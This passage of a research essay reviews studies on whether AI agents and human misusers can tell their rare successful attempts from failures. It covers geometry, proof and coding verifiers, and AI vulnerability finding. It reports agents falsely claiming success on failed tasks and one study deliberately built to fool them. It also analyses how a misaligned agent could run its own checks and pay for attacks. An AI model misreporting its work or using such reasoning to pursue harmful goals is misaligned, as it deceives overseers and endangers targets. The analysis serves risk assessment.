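The gap between coverage and the accuracy of the selected answers can be much wider on hard problems. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on geometry and gave it 441 problems, 406 of which a specialised solver had failed to solve. A single attempt was right 24.2% of the time. With 16 attempts, coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer, was 68.9%, while a majority vote was right on 33.6%. The best selector combined voting with the scores of a trained verifier, a model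 that learns from labelled examples to predict whether an answer is correct. It was right on 38.0% of the problems, which closed only 12.5% of the gap between the majority vote and coverage. Going from 8 attempts to 16 raised coverage by 8.6 percentage points but raised the selector's accuracy by only 0.1.

Most of the loss occurred where right answers were rare. When only one of the 16 answers was right, the verifier gave it the top score 14.8% of the time, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. When three or more were right, its top choice was right 68% of the time.

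It may be impossible for any selector to close part of this gap. Yue and Qu had another model, GPT-5.4, read the derivations behind right answers to 195 of the problems without telling it that the answers were right. It found only 12 of them supported by the premises. People reviewed 20 of its verdicts and agreed with all of them, but it may have been too harsh, because about 12% of its rejections involved facts about the figure that the text didn't specify. If most of the right answers came from faulty reasoning, a careful judge has good reason to reject them, and coverage counts lucky guesses as successes that the selector should have found. The sound reasoning that Brown and colleagues found suggests that the size of this problem depends on the task.

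Lucky guesses could account for even more of the correct choices when models predict people's opinions. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with users of Hacker News, a technology forum. Models were given a user's earlier comments, a new discussion and a list of about six stances that the user might take in it. Gemini 3.7 Flash proposed several stances and a probability for each. The user's actual stance was among them 73.2% of the time, but the model chose it in only 34.8% of those cases. Since it proposed nearly four different stances each time, choosing among them at random would have been right in about 25% of those cases.

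The coverage of 73.2% is hardly better than guessing, because four stances drawn at random from a list of six would include the right one about two-thirds of the time. The selection gap therefore looks huge even though the model had little hidden knowledge for a selector to bring out. In another method, the model answered several times and then picked the answer most consistent with the others. Its answers included a correct one on just 33.8% of the tasks. It chose correctly in 81% of those cases, but only because its answers were so alike that there was little to choose between. Both methods were right about a quarter of the time.

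### Judges from outside

Other models can be much better selectors than the one that produced the answers. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct answer exam questions 100 times each and combined the verdicts of 33 other models in a system called Weaver. Some of these judges were far better than others, so Weaver has to work out which to trust, and it does so from how often they agree. If two judges make their mistakes independently, the share of all answers that both accept is

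*p* *t*₁ *t*₂ + (1 − *p*) *f*₁ *f*₂

With 33 judges there are 528 pairs, which give 528 equations like this one for only 66 unknown rates. Weaver finds the rates that fit these equations best and gives more weight to the more accurate judges. It needs the answer key for only 1% of the questions, mainly to estimate *p*.

Averaged over four sets of questions, the first answer was right 68.4% of the time, a majority vote 72.2% and Weaver's choice 87.7%. Coverage, the share of questions for which at least one sampled answer was right, was 91.9%. A self-verification method did about as well as taking the first answer, scoring 78.1% against 78.0% on MATH-500 and 43.1% against 42.9% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Nearly all of Weaver's improvement came from the outside judges and the weighting.

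The table compares these results with the geometry experiment and with the software repairs of Sunkaraneni and colleagues. The last column gives the share of the distance from a single attempt to coverage that the selector recovered. (For geometry it is higher than 12.5% because Yue and Qu start from the majority vote.)

| Task | Attempts | One attempt is right | Coverage | Chosen attempt is right | Share of possible gain |
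|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry, Yue and Qu | 16 | 24.2% | 68.9% | 38.0% | 31% |
| GPQA Diamond, Saad-Falcon and colleagues | 100 | 42.9% | 81.0% | 72.1% | 77% |
| MATH-500, Saad-Falcon and colleagues | 100 | 78.0% | 98.6% | 93.4% | 75% |
| MMLU Pro, Saad-Falcon and colleagues | 100 | 69.9% | 92.0% | 90.2% | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Sunkaraneni and colleagues | 8 | 67.0% | 79.0% | 76.4% | 78% |

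The rows differ in models, selectors and tasks, so they can't show that rare success causes poor selection. But Weaver also had trouble on AIMO 2024, competition problems for which the pool contained very few correct answers.

GPQA and MMLU Pro are multiple-choice tests, so a judge that picks the best of the listed options does much the same work as someone taking the exam. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) compares how well judges answer questions about videos with and without candidate answers to choose from. The better a judge was at answering by itself, the less it gained from seeing the candidates. On one benchmark, having a second model choose the answer raised accuracy to 87.2%, from 79.2% with a majority vote. On another it made no significant difference, and on a third, where voting already reached 91%, it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. This limits what outside judges can do for a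 misaligned agent. If the agent has access to a model that could do the task, it would do better to give that model the task than to have it search through a hundred failed attempts.

### Models that grade their own proofs

Proofs are a better test of self-verification than exam answers, because guessing rarely produces a complete proof. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model that wrote and assessed a proof in one go tended to declare it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They then trained the model to assess its own proofs more accurately.

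Mathematicians scored a collection of proofs as 0, ½ or 1, and a verifier learned to predict the scores and list the flaws. The verifier could have earned full marks by giving a bad proof the right score but inventing its flaws, so a second verifier checked that the flaws were real. The proof-writing model then had to write a proof followed by a critique of it. Proof quality made up 76% of its reward and the critique's accuracy 24%, so a model with a bad proof earned more by admitting the errors than by claiming success.

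The trained model wrote 64 proofs of each competition problem, criticised each proof 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human scored 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified real faults in its own work. Training improved both the proofs and the judging, so these scores don't measure how much of a selection gap the judging closed. They do rule out any general claim that language models can't check difficult work without outside help.

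*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured the error rates of such selectors. The paper's system, built from three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, reached a gold medal score at IMO 2026 without a proof checker or any other tool. The three versions also judged 300 proofs, of which a jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rated about 41% correct. The last column of the table applies the acceptance formula to the same error rates with a success rate of 1%.

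| Selector | *t* | *f* | An accepted proof is correct | The same if *p* were 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General version, 8 of 8 judgements in favour | 77.2% | 31.6% | 63% | 2.4% |
| One specialised version, 8 of 8 | 30.9% | 4.5% | 83% | 6.5% |
| Two specialised versions, 16 of 16 | 18.7% | 1.1% | 92% | 14.7% |
| Two specialised versions, at least 12 of 16 | 69.1% | 25.4% | 65% | 2.7% |

The system used the strict panel in the third row, which rejects more than four out of five correct proofs. This is acceptable because rejecting a proof only leads to another round of attempts, whereas accepting a wrong one ends the search. With a success rate of 1%, however, most of the proofs that even this panel accepted would be wrong. The last column is probably too pessimistic, since Moshkov and colleagues deliberately included many wrong proofs that had scored well, and most wrong proofs are easier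 to catch.

The strict panel accepted 25 proofs, of which 23 were fully correct and one had a trivial flaw. The remaining proof relied on an invalid step and deserved no points, yet all three versions gave it full marks in all eight of their judgements.

### From exam questions to a misaligned agent

The conjecture concerns the difference between an AI's choices and a person's, but these experiments mostly compare the AI's choices with an answer key. One of the few comparisons with people comes from IMO 2026, where official graders marked the six proofs that the Nemotron system submitted. The graders gave full marks to the four proofs that the strict panel had accepted, and one point out of seven to each of the two it had not. Models and people therefore agreed on which of the six proofs were complete, but they disagreed about partial credit. Nemotron's own judges and the outside jury both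 gave the two failed proofs too many points, which put their totals at about 32, compared with the official 30.

Six proofs are a very small sample, and the graders saw only the system's final choices, so the result can't show how well they would have chosen from the hundreds of proofs in the pool. The graders were also expert mathematicians, and most misusers would have much less expertise in their own field.

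An agent might also lack the computing power. The Nemotron system used about 4,800 hours of processor time on some of Nvidia's best chips for six problems, which would be hard to hide. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a much less demanding judge, a model of only 400 million parameters that imitates Weaver. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy with 0.03% of the computation. But it was trained on the same kind of questions it later judged, and an agent would need suitable training examples for its own harmful task.

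AI companies have good commercial reasons to train models to assess their own work, so a misaligned agent may acquire the skill without seeking it. It is unclear how far this skill would carry over from mathematics to something like a break-in. Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model to predict which questions it could answer. After training on trivia alone, it ranked a programming task it could do above one it couldn't 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Training that included programming tasks raised this to 88%.

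Some harmful tasks resemble those on which models were worst at choosing among their own answers. To manipulate someone, an agent has to predict how that person will react, and in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, models were not much better than chance at choosing among such predictions. A human manipulator working from the same written comments might not do much better.

Experiments on programming tasks probably understate how well an agent would do in practice, because they usually forbid it to run anything. Buvanesh and colleagues found an example by accident. Their benchmark required a finished program in a single reply and allowed no tools. On one problem, 5.8% of the model's first 128 replies tried to test the code instead of submitting it, and all of these counted as failures. After several rounds in which the model wrote new answers based on its earlier ones, the share rose to 40%.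 An agent with a computer could have run those tests and used the results to choose among its answers.

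## Experiments in which agents check their own work

An agent can run a program it has written and look at the output before deciding whether it has finished, while a model that only answers has to judge the program by reading it. An agent can also query a database to see whether a payment went through, or open the file it tried to create. These external checks may help it do better than models that choose among sampled answers by opinion alone. But the agent has to pick the check itself, and an easy one, such as whether the program runs without an error message, can miss a wrong result.

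The agent also decides when to stop. If it stops and reports success, it has accepted the attempt, so every false success is a wrong attempt that the selector accepted. The share of an agent's failures that it reports as successes is therefore an estimate of *f*.

### Ten agents at the command line

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured *t* and *f* for ten models as agents on TerminalBench2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Each model tried every task three times. Three language models, one of which was also among the ten under test, read the records and marked when the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers replayed the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh machine and ran the official grader to find out whether the solution was right when the agent began to check it.

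One task was to complete a formal proof that *n* + *m* equals *m* + *n*. The agent's first version contained a faulty step. The agent ran the proof checker, read the error message, replaced the step and ran the checker again, this time without an error. Self-checking worked well here because the task came with a checker that tests everything the task requires.

The agents started a check after 99.5% of their complete solutions, without being instructed to. Luo and colleagues counted only checks that produced outside evidence, such as running the program, and not remarks that the code looked right. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. Correct solutions passed 90.3% of the time, which is *t*. But the checks caught only 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and nearly all the other wrong ones passed, so *f* was about 38%.

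Of the solutions that passed, 51.5% were correct. The figure is that high only because about a third of all first solutions were correct. If one in a hundred had been, only 2.3% of accepted solutions would be correct at the same error rates. The invented selector used earlier to illustrate the formula had a realistic *t* of 90%, but its *f* of 5% was far too low. Given a hundred possible attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, an agent with the measured rates would succeed 2.3% of the time if every failure ended the venture, 19% if one in ten did, and 51% if one in a hundred did. With no selection, the figures are 1%, 9% and 44%.

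The stronger models caught a smaller share of their own mistakes. GPT-5.5 caught 49.6% of its wrong solutions, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B caught 69.8%. This fits Iyengar's finding that *f* rises with the capability of the model whose work is judged. The likely reason is that a strong model's remaining mistakes are subtler, so it would be unwise to expect *f* to fall on its own as models improve. Solutions that GPT-5.5 passed were still more likely to be correct (64%, against 30% for the small model), because it wrote many more correct solutions in the first place.

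The agents repaired only 49.4% of the errors they detected, ranging from 24% for the weakest model to 76% for the strongest repairer. Average accuracy rose from 31.9% at the first complete solution to 57.3% at the end of the run. This checking and repair happens within one attempt, so it raises *p* as much for a criminal who uses the agent as for an agent on its own. Only the remaining ability to tell a good finished run from a bad one is relevant to the conjecture.

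These rates describe the first round of checking, and later rounds may catch more. They also depend on annotations by models, which agreed with people on 77% to 87% of a small sample. Agents can also be trained to check their work better. Once a weaker model had a complete solution, Luo and colleagues had a stronger model take over to check and repair it. They then trained the weaker model to imitate the stronger one. Training three models this way raised their success rates by 10 to 17 percentage points, partly because their first solutions also improved.

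### Claims of success

A simpler way to study self-checking is to compare what agents claim with what they did. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) does this with AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps such as email, payments and shopping. When an agent finishes a task, it writes "success" or "fail" to a database, and separate tests check the state of the apps. Agents wrote "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs in which they recorded either result.

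The study's totals also allow an estimate of *t*. The agents wrote "fail" 454 times and were right every time, so they never rejected a success. They wrote "success" about 2,000 times and were right in 29% of cases. These agents used older models such as GPT-4o. Newer models, tested on simulated customer service, varied widely. GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% of its failures, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. Qwen reasoned at length, but it used that reasoning to argue that the action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

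Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, gave agents 35 tasks that each required installing a tool that searches software for faults and running it on a real project. Mini-SWE-Agent, a general-purpose agent, reported success on every task, whether it ran on the model DeepSeek-V3.2 or on GPT-5-nano. A manual check found that it had succeeded on 57% of the tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 9% with GPT-5-nano. Because *t* and *f* are both 100%, its reports give no information about which attempts succeeded.

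Several agents in this study stopped as soon as the tool had printed its help text, or after they had run it on a toy file instead of the project. Their checks had passed, but they had checked the wrong thing. In one run the agent made the opposite mistake. It completed a valid analysis, with three warnings, but a leftover status message led it to treat its whole environment as broken, and it never recognised that it had succeeded. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), on agents that move through simulated rooms, has many more cases of this second mistake. The model InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 episodes and failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving.

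Bouzenia and colleagues also built their own agent. When it claims success, a separate call to the same model judges the claim from the collected evidence alone, such as commands and output files, and can send the agent back to work. With DeepSeek-V3.2, this agent reported success on 94% of tasks and achieved it on 91%. In a later comparison, removing the separate judge cut real success from 89% to 69%, while using a judge from a different model family gave 80%. Each variant ran only once. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged success far better when it had to look at the evidence, so Mini-SWE-Agent's useless reports don't show the limit of what the model can recognise. A misaligned agent with control over its own working methods could set up such a check for itself.

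External checks can also give false results. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), researchers altered websites while agents were using them. Gemini 3.1 Pro requested a return from a shop, received a forged message that the request had gone through, and stopped without checking the order's status. Four of the six text-based agents declared the task complete at the end of at least 99% of the altered runs, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Defenders could exploit this by having a computer system show intruders convincing false successes, which would raise an AI intruder's *f* but may fool human intruders as well.

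### Agents that write their own checking programs

Most of the checks so far were quick ones that an agent made before moving on. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), checking was the agent's only job. The agent received a task's instructions and environment and had to write a program that passes every valid solution and fails every invalid one. It could test the program on solutions it made up. The researchers then ran the program on solutions the agent had not seen, using 4,993 solutions across 222 tasks.

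Across 19 models, the programs accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid ones. The best program overall, from GPT-6 Astra, accepted 67.4% and rejected 94.6%, so its *f* was at most 5.4%. The table compares this result with those of the other agents. The last column applies the acceptance formula to a task with a 1% success rate, assuming failures there would be as hard to recognise as in the experiments.

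| Selector | *t* | *f* | An accepted attempt is correct if *p* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten terminal agents, first check (Luo and colleagues) | 90% | 38% | 2.3% |
| Status reports in AppWorld (Advani) | 100% | 76% | 1.3% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 (Bouzenia and colleagues) | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Checking programs by GPT-6 Astra (Yin and colleagues) | 67% | at most 5.4% | at least 11% |

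The tasks and models differ from row to row, but the gap between the last row and the others is large enough to suggest that an agent can lower its *f* substantially by treating the check as a separate task.

These strict programs have a low *t*, which does more harm than it appears to. Extra attempts make up for a strict selector only if each correct attempt has an independent chance of acceptance, and with these programs it often doesn't. In the records of nine models that Yin and colleagues analysed in detail, between 88% and 96% of the wrongly rejected solutions were rejected by programs that rejected every solution to their task, correct or not, so more attempts at those tasks would not help the agent.

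An agent whose checking program wrongly rejects correct solutions would have trouble noticing the error. If 1% of attempts succeed, a hundred attempts will often include no correct solution, so even a sound program would reject them all. Running the program on a solution known to be correct would expose the error, but an agent still searching for a solution doesn't have one to test.

The faults were often small. In one task, the checking program had to count the office items in a customer's order. GPT-6 Astra left headphones out of the program's keyword list, so it counted two items instead of three and rejected all nine valid solutions. In another task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that rejected repairs that changed certain files, but tested it only on repairs that changed other files. Those test repairs were based on the same assumption as the checker, so they could not expose the fault,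 and neither could more repairs of the same kind.

An agent may do better when it checks its own honest attempts at a task it has chosen. Some of the invalid solutions in VerifierBench were deliberate attempts to fool the checker, which the agent wouldn't face in that case. But the checking programs did worst on tasks where they had to inspect what an agent had done to a system. They accepted an average of 28% of valid solutions on those tasks, compared with 79% on tasks where they only had to inspect the commands an agent had issued.

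### When success is out of sight

For some goals, an agent can't inspect anything that would show whether it has succeeded. Park and Choi (2026) tested one such goal in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* An agent edited a website's sign-up pages to get more visitors to sign up. The visitors were simulated, and the simulation calculated the number of sign-ups from four properties of the pages: whether there was a clear button to press, the size of the page, the number of steps the visitor had to complete and the length of the text. The agent knew none of this, and the researchers confirmed before every run that it had no network connection to the simulation.

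The work went in cycles. The agent proposed a change, and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. An accepted change went live; after a rejection the site returned to its previous state. Then the agent heard the verdict and tried again, for six cycles in all. Park and Choi ran this three times with each of three evaluators:

- The agent's own verdict, which accepted a change if the agent had edited the files and given a reason for the edit.
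- A separate judge, a stronger model that read the new pages, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to demand evidence and to reject by default.
- The simulation itself, which accepted a change only if sign-ups rose.

The main measure was the false-progress rate, the share of accepted changes that had not raised sign-ups. (It is one minus the probability that an accepted attempt is correct.) The agent said that its change was an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the changes were not, so the false-progress rate for its own verdict was 0.56. The judge accepted five of the eight real improvements put to it (*t* = 63%) and four of the ten changes that did not help (*f* = 40%), so its rate was 0.44. For the simulation the rate was zero by definition.

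One run in which the agent judged its own work shows what went wrong. Sign-ups rose from 33 to 47 when the agent removed two needless steps, to 95 when it rewrote a dull front page around a clear button, and to 104 when it removed another step. It then added praise from users, an email field and a testimonial, all standard advice for such pages. Each addition lowered sign-ups, which ended at 91. Plausible changes helped while there were obvious faults to fix but not afterwards, and nothing on the page showed that this had changed.

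Park and Choi then changed the goal to five written requirements that anyone could check by looking at the pages, including an email field, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge's false-progress rate fell from 0.44 to 0.00, and the judge accepted every real improvement. The agent's own verdict scored 0.50.

The judge's result supports the paper's conclusion that the judge struggled with the first goal because of what it could see, not how well it could reason. But a person couldn't judge success either if the outcome were hidden. Park and Choi cite experiments on real websites in which about two-thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to help or did harm. A human misuser has the advantage on such a task only if the human can see the outcome and the agent can't, and the agent needs very little feedback to catch up. Average sign-ups ended at 113 when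 the simulation decided which changes to accept, compared with 77 when the agent decided and 87 when the judge did. They still ended at 110 when the agent was told only whether the simulation had accepted each change, without any numbers.

The agent's score of 0.50 on the visible goal is weak evidence that it could not tell whether five simple requirements were met. The rule accepted any edit that came with a reason, so 0.50 is the share of edits that made no difference. The judge's instructions said to check the work against the list of requirements and reject it if it fell short, but the agent's instructions did not. The experiment is also small, with one agent model and 18 cycles for each evaluator and goal.

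### Reported success and believed success

An agent's reported success is what it says when it stops, and its believed success is the judgement it would act on if it stood to lose by being wrong. The two can differ because of how developers train agents. If a grader sometimes rewards a false claim of success and never rewards an admission of failure, claiming success is the better policy regardless of what the agent has noticed. Shao and colleagues removed this incentive for mathematical proofs by rewarding their model for honest criticism of its own work, but most agents have had no such training. A misaligned agent choosing which of its break-in programs to use gains nothing by overstating their success, so its *f* could be much lower than its reports suggest.

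Some false reports clearly have little to do with judgement. Advani excluded two agent designs from the AppWorld figures because they wrote "success" at the end of every run they completed, about 2,600 in all. For these designs, the word was simply the way to end a run. *Done, But Not Sure* describes agents that reported success after making no progress, and acknowledges that its test can't distinguish an agent that misjudged the task from one that reports success as a default way to exit.

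Other agents had seen evidence against their own claims of success. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test on business software, Claude Opus 4.6 entered a bill, noticed that it had the wrong date, called the result a partial success and began to correct it. Forty-one steps later it had changed its assessment, and it ended by claiming success on a task it had failed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) lists 56 claims in which an agent presented a partial check as proof that the work functioned. One agent gave an assurance that a program would start normally after running a test that never used the program's real services.

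The most suggestive result comes from *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), in which two agents controlled robot arms in tasks such as inserting a graphics card. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, ended 82.1% of its failed episodes by claiming completion, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, did so in 70.9% of its own. A fresh judge then looked at the final camera images, which the agents had already received, and recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. This suggests that the agents could usually have known they had failed, but it doesn't prove that they did, because the fresh judge didn't have the long history of plans and commands that may have led the agents to believe they had succeeded.

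*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports contrary evidence. A second agent built on the same model read a finished software repair, which it could not run, and estimated the probability that it worked instead of just claiming that it did or didn't. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of the repairs worked. The estimates also hardly distinguished good repairs from bad ones. Given one of each, the model would have rated the good one higher 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

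Kaddour and colleagues then told the agent to look for bugs before it answered. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points for good repairs and 12 for bad ones, so it became less confident but no better at telling them apart. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 8 points for good repairs and 16 for bad ones, which suggests it had some knowledge that the ordinary question had not brought out, though with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. Lowering all estimates by about the same amount can reduce overconfidence, but it doesn't help a selector choose between good and bad attempts.

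Luo and colleagues classified what the agents' checks turned up rather than what the agents said about it, so their figures are less exposed to the problem. A wrong solution counted as caught if the output showed the fault, even if the agent overlooked it. The *f* of 38% therefore isn't a result of agents exaggerating in their reports, but it could still reflect training that rewarded them for stopping after a few reassuring tests.

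An experiment could separate the two explanations by stopping an agent just before its final report and copying the complete state of the run. One copy would finish as usual. A second would have to decide, without issuing another command, whether to submit the work or withdraw it. The penalty for submitting a failure would be larger than the reward for submitting a success. A third copy would face the same choice but could run more checks first. The official grader would then give *t* and *f* for each copy.

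If the second copy withdrew many more of the failures and few of the successes, that would mean the agent had known more than it reported. If it withdrew both equally, it had only become more cautious, as GPT-5.2-Codex did. If only the third copy improved, the agent could have found out whether it had succeeded but had not made the effort. All three results would matter for a misaligned agent, but only the second copy measures belief.

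The test would match the conjecture more closely if the agent succeeded at its tasks only about once in a hundred attempts and had to pick one attempt from its own finished runs, while a human expert with the same access picked from the same runs. An agent that works for points may still be trying to satisfy a grader, so researchers could also train a model to pursue some harmless aim of its own in a closed environment, where it reports to nobody and can reach the next stage only by using an attempt that worked.

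## Security tests in which software confirms success

The agents in those experiments mostly had to invent their own checks, and many of the checks were poor. Computer security has some very good ones. An agent can observe whether a malformed file crashes a program or whether a stolen password opens an account. For tasks like these, the conjecture's third assumption, that the AI has no external check, is false. Neither a person nor an agent needs much judgement to read an error report, though the person's judgement may still be better.

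### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company kept it from general release. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they tested it in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a piece of software and its source code in a sealed-off environment with no internet connection and asked the model to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the software to test the guess. It repeated this until it gave up or wrote a report with a demonstration of the flaw. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, to avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times. The model had first rated the files from 1 to 5 for how likely they were to contain something interesting, and the copies started with the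 highest-rated files.

One target was OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws. The most serious was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Finding the flaw meant paying for the whole search and then identifying the successful run.

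(These weren't a thousand attempts at one task with a success rate of 0.1%. Most copies were working on files that had nothing to do with this flaw. Spreading the copies over different files is a cheap way to keep attempts from all failing for the same reason.)

Carlini and colleagues could easily tell when an attempt succeeded because they concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't touch. A tool called AddressSanitizer adds checks to a program so that it stops with an error report when this happens. The model's demonstration of a flaw succeeds if it triggers this report. Carlini and colleagues found no false positives in several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library. They had also sent the developers of the Firefox browser 112 flaws found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all were real.

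If the false acceptance rate is zero, every accepted attempt is a real success, however rare success is. Finding no errors in 112 reports is good evidence that fewer than 3% of such reports are wrong.

But AddressSanitizer detects only memory errors. A logic flaw, such as a mistake in a login page's code that lets strangers in as administrators, may never cause one. Mythos Preview found many logic flaws too, but Carlini and colleagues write that they didn't have the near-perfect way of confirming these that they had for memory errors.

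### Real flaws and important flaws

A crash shows that a flaw is real, but the flaw may affect only an obscure configuration or be useless to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues therefore gave each report to a fresh copy of Mythos Preview and asked whether the flaw was real and interesting. They sent the reports on the most severe flaws to professional reviewers. Across 198 reports, the reviewers' severity ratings matched the model's exactly 89% of the time and were within one level 98% of the time.

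That agreement is impressive, but it is easier to agree when most of the flaws under review come from the top of the scale. Agreement was lower in a larger sample. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on the first weeks of a programme that used the model to find flaws in important software. Reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that the model had found in open-source software and rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% of them real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, so the model had overrated almost a third of the real flaws.

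The people who maintain the software were harsher still. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, went through the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger that had ratings from both sides. Claude had called 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. (Maintainers know best how people use their software, though they may also be slow to call it dangerous.)

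Even the judgement that a flaw is real can be disputed. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows that by November 2026, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidate flaws and found 94.2% of those reviewed to be valid. That figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix, for example because ordinary use never reaches the faulty code.

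The results were much worse when nobody used a crash detector. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he writes that someone with access to Mythos Preview sent him a report listing five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities in curl. The model had checked each one by rereading the source code. Stenberg's team spent some hours on them and concluded that one was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* covers another 45 AI reports. The team accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as just bugs.

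| Findings | Number reviewed | Real fault | Important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws, checked with a memory-error detector (Carlini and colleagues) | 112 | 100% | not given |
| Open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical (Anthropic) | 1,752 | 90.6% | 62.4% high or critical |
| Mythos Preview's report on curl (Stenberg) | 5 | 40% | 20% a vulnerability |
| Other AI reports on curl (Stenberg) | 45 | 91% | 11% a vulnerability |

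Curl is a hard case because other AI tools had already led to between two and three hundred fixes in the preceding months, so few vulnerabilities can have remained. When there is little to find, even a careful selector passes mostly false alarms. The model was weak at judging which bugs were security risks, but it did better with ordinary bugs. Stenberg saw barely any false positives among the roughly twenty in its report on curl.

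This weakness may matter less to an attacker than the table suggests. Defenders use a severity rating to judge how much harm a flaw could do across everyone who uses the software. An attacker only needs to know whether the flaw can be exploited on one target, and can often find out by testing an attack on a copy. Carlini and colleagues give an example from FreeBSD, another operating system. Mythos Preview wrote a working attack program for a flaw that a reader of the source code might have dismissed as harmless, because a standard protection should have blocked any attack. The program's success showed that the protection didn't apply there.

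Several benchmarks now use software to measure how useful a flaw is. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which breaks an attack on part of the Chrome browser into 16 capabilities and tests for each one automatically, with no human or AI judge. Crashing the program earns only the lower grades. To earn the higher ones, an attack must keep working when the memory layout changes, so a lucky guess won't pass. Mythos Preview reached the top grade on 21 of 41 flaws. In SCONE-bench, models steal from simulated financial contracts and are scored by how much money they take.

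A third benchmark, ExploitGym, hides a secret string, called a flag, behind each of 898 known flaws. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags within the time limit, but only 157 of them through the intended flaw. It is reasonable to score the other 69 as failures, since the benchmark measures skill with a particular flaw, but an attacker would count all 226 as successes.

### What the human selector adds

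One evening, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take control of a program remotely, and by morning they had a complete, working attack. They didn't need expertise to tell that it worked, because they could run it. Specialists such as Carlini and colleagues relied on the same evidence. After days of studying two of the model's attack programs, they were still much surer that the programs worked than that their own explanation of them was right.

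Here the misuser and the agent would have nearly the same *t* and *f*, since both get them from the same tool. Both can also fail in private, because anyone can download OpenBSD and crash it on their own machine without alerting anyone. The tests refute nearly all of the conjecture for finding memory errors in public software.

People at Anthropic provided the sealed environment, the detector and the money. An agent acting alone would have to obtain all of these, and $20,000 worth of computing is harder to hide than one run. These requirements make it harder for the agent to make attempts, but no harder for it to tell which attempt worked.

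A perfect check also can't help when no attempt succeeds. Mythos Preview scanned the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, several thousand times and found many flaws, including some that an attacker could trigger remotely. It couldn't turn any of those remote flaws into a successful attack. A person given the same failed attempts would have done no better, unless they could repair one.

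### The price of a success

When a check is reliable and failure is harmless, the main limit on repeated attempts is money. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models, therefore proposes measuring the expected cost per success. This is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded, which equals the average cost of a run divided by the success rate *p*. In one of Irregular's examples, a task about misused cryptography, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, so a success cost $224. In another, which involved moving through a network, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, so a success cost $965. Many criminals could afford either amount, despite the low success rates.

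The expected cost is an average, so an unlucky attacker will spend more. An attacker with $224 to spend on the cryptography task has about a 64% chance of at least one success. Raising that chance to 95% takes 175 runs, which cost $667.

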